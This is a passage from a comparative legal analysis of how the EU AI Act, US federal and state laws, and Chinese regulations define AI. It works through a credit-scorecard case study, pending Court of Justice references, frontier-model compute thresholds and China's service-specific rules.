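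Both cards followed the same conventions but differed in who made the choices. Each band had to hold at least 5% of the borrowers, including some defaulters and some non-defaulters. With a few exceptions, the weights had to rise or fall steadily, so that a higher income could never count against someone.

For the semi-automated card, a decision tree algorithm set the bands. It tried possible cut points in a variable such as income, kept the one that best separated defaulters from everyone else, and repeated the search within each part until it reached the limits. Another program added variables one at a time, taking the one that most improved the predictions, and stopped when the next gain was too small. For the manual card, people set the cut points themselves by looking at tables of default rates. They dropped any variable whose bands they couldn't explain intuitively, and kept each of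 the others if it passed a fixed test of predictive value. A computer then fitted the final regression for both cards.

| | Semi-automated card | Manual card |
|---|---|---|
| Bands | Decision tree (Level 3a) | People (Level 0) |
| Choice of variables | Stepwise program (Level 2) | People, with a fixed cut-off |
| Final model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression (Level 1) |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
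| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
| Level of the whole system | 3a | 1 |

AUROC is the probability that a card ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The semi-automated card ranks about 15 more of every 10,000 such pairs correctly. Average precision is higher when the actual defaulters are concentrated near the top of a card's list of risky borrowers. A random list would score about 0.07, since about 7% of the borrowers defaulted. The gap between the cards is wider on this measure, which Poretschkin and Naeven consider more robust when defaults are rare, but it is still small.

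The two cards also give people similar scores. For an applicant who earns 4,000 a month and made one payment 30 to 59 days late in the last two years, the semi-automated card gives −3 points for income and −13 for the late payment. The manual card gives −2 and −14, so the total is −16 on both. The cards differ more for someone who earns 3,200 and has no such late payments. That person's two scores add up to 3 points on one card and 6 on the other, and a 3-point gap changes the estimated odds of repayment by about 11%.

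Poretschkin and Naeven assign a whole system the level of its highest component, so the first card is at Level 3a and the second at Level 1. If paragraph 42 excludes plain regression, the first card is an AI system, presumably a high-risk one because it is used for credit scoring, and the second is ordinary software that carries no duties under the Act. A rejected applicant could not tell which kind of card the bank used.

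An inspector who saw only the finished card could not tell the two apart either, because both consist of bands, points and a regression. The authority would need the development records. Poretschkin and Naeven stress that assessing the parts separately gives the wrong answer. The decision tree on its own is not an AI system, because it only divides a variable into bands and does not predict anything. The final regression on its own would suggest Level 1.

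Human edits also complicate the classification. On the semi-automated card, two neighbouring income bands (from about 3,330 to 3,920, and from there to 4,620) both earn −3 points, and a human expert would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven think the card would stay at Level 3a because the tree's structure would survive. If the expert instead discarded all the tree's cut points and set new ones, they think the capability to infer would disappear. They don't discuss an analyst who looks at the tree's result and then writes down round numbers close to it. A bank that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties would have a reason to try this, though its card would be slightly less accurate.

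There seems to be little reason to give a borrower fewer protections because an analyst, rather than an algorithm, chose 3,000 as a cut-off. The finished cards are equally easy to read, and both were built from the same past lending records, so either could reproduce any unfairness in them. One argument for treating the cards differently is that people checked every band on the manual card and rejected variables that made no intuitive sense, which may catch some of the errors that worry regulators.

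The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is also a matter of degree. Poretschkin and Naeven consider a scale from 0 to 100 that an algorithm may cut only at whole numbers. With one cut there are 99 possibilities, which people could list in advance, so the algorithm only selects from that list (Level 2). With ten cuts there are about 16 trillion, so for practical purposes the algorithm constructs the result from the data (Level 3). No one has said at what point between one cut and ten a system moves from the uncertain zone into the definition.

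Paragraph 49 could even undo the distinction. If the manual card counts as a basic statistical rule, the semi-automated card might also fall outside the definition, because a basic rule very nearly matched its performance. Poretschkin and Naeven don't draw this conclusion, and the Commission's examples in that paragraph are much simpler than a scorecard, but a lender could still make the argument from the wording.

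### How industry, lawyers and data protection officers responded

In the Commission's consultation before the guidelines, Poretschkin and Naeven report, credit industry representatives repeatedly doubted whether logistic regression models should count as AI. They cite the response of the Association of Consumer Credit Information Suppliers, a trade body for credit bureaus. Paragraph 42 largely answers those doubts, but its wording is unclear, so the industry can't be sure of it.

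In February 2025, Data Protection Report predicted that financial firms would welcome the draft's sentence on regression, because lenders use these methods for consumer credit and insurers use them to underwrite life and health policies. It said an exclusion could be "hugely impactful", since many systems would leave the high-risk regime entirely. But it was critical of the draft overall, finding no obvious logic behind the examples and suggesting that the Commission was trying to be conservative and business-friendly at once. The Commission kept the sentence on regression word for word in the version it adopted that July.

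The firm advised companies to spend little time on the definition. They can safely set aside word processors and ordinary spreadsheet editors. For anything else, they should first check whether the Act bans the practice or lists the use as high-risk, and consider the definition only if it does. Arguing that a banned practice doesn't involve AI is probably a waste of effort, because the practice is likely to cause trouble under other laws too. This is good advice for most companies, but it doesn't help lenders much, because their use is listed as high-risk and the definition is the only question left.

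Data Protection Report also doubted that the exclusion would cover regression combined with other techniques, as in an image classifier that also uses reinforcement learning. Its reasoning, that such a system is no longer simple, might apply to the semi-automated scorecard too.

Data protection officers, who oversee an organisation's handling of personal data, have received rather different guidance. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a short guide written for the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations, covers the seven elements but leaves out the four exclusions. Its conclusion includes "statistical methods" among the techniques developers use to build AI systems. An officer who relied on the guide would probably classify both scorecards as AI, while a lawyer who relied on paragraph 42 might classify neither as AI.

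A lender that follows the Commission's guidelines therefore takes a risk, because the courts or the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act may disagree with them. According to Data Protection Report, breaching the high-risk duties can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The exemption for systems already on the market reduces the risk for existing scorecards, but it doesn't apply to the Act's bans.

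### Two references from Sofia

Two cases about the Act have reached the Court of Justice so far. The Sofia District Court referred both for a preliminary ruling, a procedure in which a national court asks the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law and then decides the dispute itself.

The earlier one, C-806/24, dates from 25 November 2024. The telephone company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer over unpaid bills, which its software calculated automatically. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, the customer argues that Article 86(1) of the AI Act entitles him to an explanation. That provision gives people a right to a clear account of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

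The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions from the Sofia court. It asks, among other things, whether it can demand the company's source code, and whether lawyers or judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must take part in running such a system. Seven of the questions concern only how the company calculated compensation and part-month charges. None concerns Article 3(1), and the court uses "artificial intelligence" and automated decisions interchangeably. The difference matters because software that applies a tariff to recorded usage looks much like the invoice program in the Commission's excluded category. But the Court of Justice could resolve the Article 86 issue without deciding whether the software is AI, because telephone billing is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III.

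Covington expected a judgment by mid-2026, but the Court appears to have issued neither a judgment nor an Advocate General's opinion by early December. In July 2025 the Sofia court sent a further request in proceedings between the same parties. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the Court of Justice dismissed that request on 18 December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because it did not contain enough information.

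The other case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. An expert used software to prepare a report for the court. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports that the software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. Its developer did not intend it for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its results against his own knowledge. EU Law Radar's commentary *Case C-245/25, DZI* sets out the court's ten questions and lists the case as pending.

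This reference bears more directly on the definition. The Sofia court asks whether a "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert whose report the court will rely on. Annex III lists systems that assist a judicial authority in researching facts and applying the law. EU Law Radar thinks that, read literally, this entry does not cover the program, because an expert is not a judicial authority. It also sees an argument for coverage, because errors and opacity in the software affect the judgment regardless of who runs it. It suggests that the Court of Justice could draw on its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores under data protection law.

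If the Court adopts the literal reading, it won't need to decide whether the software is AI. It may not even reach that question, because the Sofia court also asks whether it can seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that neither case can succeed under Article 86, at least for now, and that both have structural problems beyond timing.

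The Court is also strict about answering only what a national court needs to decide its case. On 19 November 2026 it refused for that reason to examine a Maltese gambling law for an Austrian court (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24*, 2026). A ruling on Article 3(1) therefore looks unlikely in the billing case and only somewhat more likely in the accident case. Even a ruling on the accident software might not help lenders, because if the program applies equations that people wrote, the case concerns the exclusion for human-defined rules, not regression.

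A dispute over a credit scorecard would raise the question directly, but the high-risk duties for credit scoring do not begin until December 2027, and a case would then take time to reach the EU Court of Justice. The Act's bans already apply, so the Court could consider the definition sooner if a company accused of breaking one argues that its software is not AI.

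## How do laws in the United States define AI?

The United States has no single federal definition of AI, and no federal statute that imposes general duties on whatever meets a definition, as the EU AI Act does. Congress has written several definitions, mostly to organise research and spending, and other federal texts often reuse two of them. The states have mostly taken theirs from the OECD. A few states also regulate the most powerful models. California and New York identify those models by the computing power used to train them, so these laws hardly depend on a definition of AI.

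### The two definitions that others borrow

Congress wrote the older one in 2018, in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019. It lists five kinds of thing that count as AI:

- a system that copes with changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or that gets better at its task as it takes in data;
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
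- a system that its makers designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system that its makers designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and reasoning.

Meeting any one of these five is enough. Congress wrote that the term "includes" them, which leaves some room to argue that other things qualify.

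In the handbook edited by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton attributes the breadth of this definition to the needs of the Department of Defense. The department needed a common vocabulary and a basis for large budgets, and a wide definition let one senior official oversee very different projects. Dalton thinks the same breadth encourages "AI washing", the labelling of conventional software as AI to win money or prestige. He also considers the definition a poor template for regulation, because vague wording makes it easier for contractors to claim that their software is AI when they want defence funding, and for companies to deny it when they face legal duties.

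The other definition comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a programme to coordinate federal AI research. The text in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) adds a sentence to the OECD's 2019 wording, in which AI systems perceive environments, abstract them into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models for inference.

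It isn't clear whether that further sentence is a condition or only a description. If it is only a description, the hand-written benefits rule is AI, because it is a machine-based system that makes decisions for an objective people set. If it is a condition, the rule is not AI, because officials wrote the model instead of producing it by automated analysis. The answer has mattered little so far, because the Act puts no duties on products.

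The table applies both definitions to the five test systems. Its last column shows how the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) interprets section 238(g) for federal agencies.

| Test system | 2020 Initiative Act | Section 238(g) | Section 238(g) as OMB reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Protein-design model | Yes as a working product, doubtful as a file of parameters | Yes, perhaps even as a file | Yes |
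| Credit scorecard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-written benefits rule | Depends on the further sentence | Arguably | No |
| Caseworker's risk score | Yes, if a computer derived it from data | Yes, if a computer derived it from data | Yes, if a computer derived it from data |

The 2020 Act probably covers chatbots, but this is uncertain because it predates them and never mentions generated content. Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's entry on the Act, argues that it does cover them, since prediction underlies generation and the clauses on perceiving, abstracting and inferring describe how such models learn. He worries that people will misinterpret this omission, and has drafted a replacement definition that adds generated content and adaptiveness. Section 238(g) covers chatbots more clearly because it lists both communication and neural networks, though Dalton wonders whether language models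 fit it well.

A protein-design model's file might meet section 238(g) on its own, because one of the definition's five parts covers "a set of techniques" rather than a system. This reading is strained, because a technique is a method and the file is the product of one. The benefits rule might also meet the definition through the techniques part, because deciding who qualifies for an allowance is a cognitive task when a caseworker does it, and Dalton accepts that this part could include rule-based systems.

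### What federal agencies must treat as AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, contains the current instructions to federal agencies on their own use of AI. It replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, and OMB's list of memoranda, whose latest entry is dated 24 June 2026, shows no replacement. The only later memorandum about AI on that list, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is limited to large language models. It defines them as generative models that can answer prompts in natural language because they were trained on "vast, diverse datasets". Among the five test systems, only the chatbot fits this definition.

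M-25-21 adopts section 238(g) and adds four notes on how to interpret it. One lists fields the definition includes, such as machine learning and generative AI. Another excludes robotic process automation (software that repeats a clerk's clicks and keystrokes), any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and any system that learns only by repeating an observed practice exactly.

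The remaining two notes widen the term. Having few parameters, using a particular type of model or learning from little data does not make a system "too simple to qualify as covered AI". A system also counts whether or not it is autonomous and whether or not people oversee it. Without this second point, a vendor might have used the phrase "without significant human oversight" in section 238(g) to argue that the definition excludes the caseworker's risk score.

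Under OMB's note on simplicity, a federal agency that scores loan applicants by logistic regression is using AI, but a European bank with the same scorecard can cite paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines to say that it is not. The Commission counts old expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they reason, but OMB's exclusion seems to cover them because people wrote all their rules. Section 238(g) itself mentions reasoning, so OMB has probably narrowed the statute here.

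A court might disagree with OMB about that, especially after *Loper Bright*. But the memorandum governs only the agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so few people would be able to sue over it.

OMB's two notes solve a common problem with definitions of AI. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and judged that a quarter of the jurisdictions had one that would treat a dollar-store calculator as AI. OMB excludes the calculator because people wrote all its rules, so it doesn't need to set a minimum level of complexity. But this also excludes hand-written rules for deciding benefits. M-25-21 presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone keeps a benefit, and agencies must test high-impact AI, assess its impact and provide a way to appeal. If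 an agency makes the same decision with hand-written rules, none of these requirements apply, although other law may still give that person an appeal.

The memorandum defines "AI system" separately, using a 2022 statute, the Advancing American AI Act. That definition covers software that uses "dynamic or static" machine learning, so it includes models whose parameters are frozen. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". Congress wrote this before word processors came with chatbots that draft whole documents, and it is hard to say whether the exclusion still applies to them. This question matters less because the memorandum's scope clause refers to "AI" rather than "AI systems".

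Walker calls OMB's use of the 2018 definition incorrect because he thinks the 2020 definition should have replaced it. That seems unfair to OMB. As Walker notes, the 2022 statute also refers back to section 238(g), and M-25-21 partly implements that statute, so any mistake was Congress's. M-25-21 also copies its definition of "AI model" word for word from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

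OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure whether to include a use in their yearly lists of AI uses. An entry on the list carries few duties, but agencies have more reason to interpret "high-impact" narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't belong in the category that needs extra risk management. If that category is high-impact AI, the advice holds only when the AI isn't a principal basis for the decision, because M-25-21 includes pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

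### How states write theirs

California's statutes once defined AI in different ways. In 2024 the legislature passed AB 2885, which added a single definition to several of the state's legal codes. It defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in its level of autonomy and can, for explicit or implicit objectives, infer from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

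This is nearly the OECD's 2023 text, with three differences. California leaves out the examples of outputs, which avoids disputes over whether a picture is a prediction or a recommendation. It adds "engineered", a term from technical standards, which Christine Custis suggests in the Cavello and colleagues handbook might cover a system's human components as well as its machine ones. That could matter for the caseworker who acts on a risk score, though "or machine-based" suggests that the legislature was mostly thinking of machines. California also describes a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", whereas the OECD had rewritten its definition to say that autonomy varies between systems. Read literally, California's version excludes a system whose autonomy never changes, which can't be what anyone intended.

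Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Its definition is almost the same as the one in Colorado's 2024 Act and covers any machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's recital 12, which explains the verb. Rumman Chowdhury, in the handbook's entry on Colorado, reads the definition as covering systems "whether rule-based, statistical, or driven by machine learning". On her reading the benefits rule is an AI system, but on the European Commission's reading of the same verb it is not. The breadth matters less in Texas because many of the Act's prohibitions require intent, such as intent to discriminate unlawfully, so an official who writes a mistaken rule in good faith is unlikely to violate the Act.

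Utah's 2024 AI Policy Act, as first enacted, defined only generative AI, meaning a system trained on data that interacts with a person through text, audio or images and produces unscripted outputs resembling a human's, with little or no human oversight. The Act's main purpose was to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with a machine. Of the five test systems, only the chatbot meets the definition. It also excludes customer-service programs that read from a script. The definition would be too narrow to be useful in a law on credit or benefits, but it covers roughly the right systems for a disclosure rule.

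### Frontier models and the size test

The 2023 executive order also tried to define potentially dangerous models. It used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control. The U.S. Code still prints the text as a note.

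Someone has to test a model to know whether it meets such a definition. For its reporting duties, the order therefore temporarily used training compute instead, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

California's SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its definition became one of the main points of dispute. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well. The second part would have covered cheaper models as methods improved, and small developers feared that it would eventually include theirs. Amendments replaced it with a cost test, so a newly trained model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed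 only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, with the 10^26 threshold still in it. The statute builds its scope in stages:

- An AI model is anything that meets California's uniform definition. The definition describes a system, so SB 53 blurs the line that other laws draw between the two.
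- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A large frontier developer is a developer of such a model whose gross revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

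The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. A company that makes small adjustments to somebody else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the test is how much computing the company itself used or intends to use.

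Frontier developers must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to SB 53 too. A protein-design model fails the generality test whatever its size. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called knowledge distillation, and the small model may gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computing. A well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing avoids the duties placed on large developers, however capable its models. But SB 53 places much lighter duties on the companies it covers than the vetoed bill did, and it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

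New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, and it exempted accredited universities doing academic research. The Act did not require a model to be general-purpose, so a protein-design model that met the thresholds would have qualified.

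Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it much closer to California's law. One change replaced the spending test with a revenue test of $500 million. Revenue is easier to check than spending on computing, but it is a weaker indicator of what a company can build. Illinois has since passed its own frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that the three states' laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

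Of the five test systems, only the chatbot could fall under California's or New York's law, and the law would apply only to the company that trained the chatbot's underlying model. A bank that adds its own instructions to another company's frontier model has no duties under either law. The size test was not meant to protect people from bad scorecards, so other laws would have to do that.

### Definitions in laws that override other laws

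A broad definition usually makes a law regulate more, but in a federal law that pre-empts (overrides) state law, it removes protections. The budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace human decisions. The bill could therefore have blocked states from enforcing a rule about credit scorecards, even if a scorecard isn't AI.

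Cavello and colleagues trace that approach to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill whose sponsors wanted to hold companies accountable for such systems. Its drafters defined the term broadly to protect more people. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

The next attempt was narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rules on scorecards would mostly have survived, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act were obvious candidates to be overridden because they regulate model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework for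 frontier safety so far but harmful on balance because of how much state law it would override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a different objection from a safety group, that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July the same two representatives introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals have joined it.

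| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill | Senate bill | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models | Approval before release | Binding standards, and power to block release |

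*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three bills is law and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, because Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

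All three proposals concern frontier or advanced AI, so they depend, to different degrees, on the boundary between frontier and ordinary models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set duties in tiers by developer size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. A company wrongly placed in a higher tier would have faced more paperwork and audits. Under the MONITOR Act, a company whose model fell within the definition couldn't release it without approval, which gives the company a much stronger reason to contest the definition or to train just below any numerical threshold.

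The SAFE AI Act would apply its tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one. This would close a gap in laws that regulate only products on the market, since a laboratory may use its most capable model for months on research that no customer sees. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities.

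A limit on growth requires a way to measure capability, which Congress would leave to an agency. *Loper Bright* makes it risky to rely on an agency's interpretation of a vague term, but Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to set a figure, so the drafters could avoid this problem by writing that power clearly. The draft's slow timetable is harder to avoid. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would not start for 18 months.

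## What does Chinese law regulate when it regulates AI?

China has had binding national rules on AI services since 2022, two years before the EU passed its AI Act. Each regulation describes a particular kind of online service, such as a feed that ranks posts or an app that generates pictures, and puts duties on the companies that offer it in mainland China. None of them defines AI in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, leads the drafting, usually with several ministries.

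All of these rules cite the Cybersecurity Law as part of their legal basis. The national legislature amended that law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms and safety supervision. It does not define AI either, and has little need to, since it puts no duties on companies.

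### Algorithms that rank and dispatch

The oldest of the rules, the Chinese central government's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), took effect on 1 March 2022 and applies to online services that use "algorithmic recommendation technology". Article 2 explains the term by listing algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter search results, or dispatch and make decisions. The list is open, because it ends with "other such algorithmic technologies".

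Under Chinese law, how the developer built the algorithm makes no difference. If a programmer writes a rule that gives each delivery order to the nearest free courier, the program would not be AI under recital 12 of the EU Act, because people alone defined the rule. In China it is a dispatching algorithm, and Article 20 requires the company to protect the couriers' pay and rest. The company's duties stay the same if it replaces the rule with a neural network. This test is more useful to the couriers, because an impossible schedule is just as hard to work whether it comes from a handwritten rule or a neural network.

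The provisions probably don't cover the simplest orderings, such as a website showing posts newest first, though the text doesn't settle it. Read literally, the list might include such a site, since newest first is a way of ranking posts. But Article 17 requires providers to let users either opt out of targeting based on their personal characteristics or switch recommendation off, and to stop the recommendation service immediately when a user switches it off. If newest-first ordering counted as recommendation, the site would have nothing left to show that user.

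Every provider must tell users that it uses such algorithms and publish their basic principles. Only services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" must also register their algorithms with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. The provisions define neither phrase. A social network plainly qualifies, while a shop that sorts its shoes by price presumably does not. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,500 to US$15,000). A Chinese company therefore has less reason than a European bank to fight over the definition, although an order to suspend its updates could cost it far more than a fine.

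### Generated text, images and voices

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect in January 2023. They define deep synthesis as technologies "such as deep learning and virtual reality" that use generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Deep learning is only an example, so a service can qualify without it. Regulators adopted the text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text already listed question-and-answer dialogue as an example, so Chinese law did not need a new definition to cover chatbots.

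The examples also include image restoration, so they cover a program that removes scratches from old photographs. Article 17 deals with this breadth by setting different labelling duties for different services. Services that might mislead the public, such as those that imitate a human conversation, a voice or a face, must put a conspicuous label on what they generate. Other services only have to give users a way to add a label. O'Shaughnessy recommends this order of drafting.

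Under the provisions, "technical supporters" also share the service provider's duties on training data and on checking their algorithms. Technical supporters are organisations that supply technology to the company running the service, which could include a developer whose model runs behind somebody else's app.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, define generative AI technology as "models and relevant technologies" that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. The definition includes none of the OECD's main terms, so a system doesn't have to infer anything, pursue an objective or have any autonomy. It also combines the model and the working product, which the EU Act separates, although the Measures place their duties on whoever provides the service.

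Almost anything that meets the definition in the generative AI measures is also deep synthesis, so a chatbot company has to comply with both sets of rules. The deep synthesis provisions require it to verify users' identities and label content. The generative AI measures also require that its training data come from lawful sources and not infringe intellectual property.

In 2025 the regulators turned to the content itself. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) define AI-generated synthetic content as information generated or synthesised "using AI technology", but do not define "AI technology". They take their scope from the three earlier rules, so they apply to a video platform that ranks its clips by algorithm even if it generates no content.

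Such a platform has to check each file that users upload. If the file's metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform says that it might be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated content. The platform never has to decide what counts as AI, because it works from evidence in the file. Content goes unlabeled if the uploader strips out the hidden label, declares nothing and evades the detector, although the rules prohibit maliciously removing a label.

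### Service to the public

To fall under the 2023 measures, a generative AI product must also be offered as a service to the public in mainland China (Article 2). The article expressly excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) highlighted this exclusion in its analysis of the final text.

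The measures do not apply to a company while it trains and tests a large language model, or while its own engineers use the model to write code. They apply once the company opens a chatbot to the public, and the training data rules then cover the pre-training it has already done. A company that plans a launch therefore has good reason to follow those rules from the start. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms.

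The measures also count access through a programming interface as providing the service, so a developer cannot avoid them just by letting another company build the app. They are less clear about a developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, because they don't mention this kind of release and a file is not obviously a service.

The result is nearly the reverse of the American frontier laws. A Chinese laboratory could train a model with ten times California's threshold of 10^26 operations and use it internally for a year without coming under the generative AI measures, while a small start-up with a public poetry generator would be covered from its first day. This scope makes sense if the danger is harmful content reaching large numbers of people, but it is poorly suited to preventing the theft of a powerful model or damage the model does inside the company.

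In spring 2026, ten government departments issued rules on ethics review that narrow this gap. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review those activities. Certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review. These duties depend on the activity, so they may apply to a laboratory long before it launches anything.

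The table applies the service rules to the five test systems.

| Test system | Algorithm provisions | Deep synthesis and generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes, if the public can use it | Yes, if the public can use it |
| Protein-design model | Doubtful | Only as a public service, and only if a protein sequence is "content" |
| Credit scorecard | Only if it selects or ranks what users see online | No |
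| Hand-written benefits rule | Probably not | No |
| Caseworker's risk score | No, because it is an internal tool | No |

These Chinese rules concern what people see online, so they leave out most systems that make decisions about people. They omit software that ranks files for a caseworker, even though it works just as a feed does when it ranks posts, because only an official sees the ranking.

China regulates many such decisions through its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. The law defines automated decision-making as the use of a computer program to automatically analyse or assess someone's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status and make a decision. The definition applies whether or not the program learned from data, so it covers the credit scorecard, including the manual version that might escape the EU Act. Read literally, it covers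 the benefits rule too. If a decision seriously affects them, people can demand an explanation, and they can refuse the decision if a program made it alone.

### Companion chatbots

Because Chinese regulators write a separate rule for each service, new products keep arriving before there is a rule for them. The privacy professionals' association IAPP notes that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on AI ethics, autonomous agents and human-like chatbots. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's overview, describes a burst of rule-making in spring 2026 that addressed some of these gaps. Besides the ethics rules, it included draft rules on digital virtual humans, standards for humanoid robots, and binding measures on AI companions.

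The companion measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 2 covers services that use AI technology to simulate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public continuing emotional interaction. This interaction includes emotional care, companionship and support in any medium. Customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, and services for education or research are excluded unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

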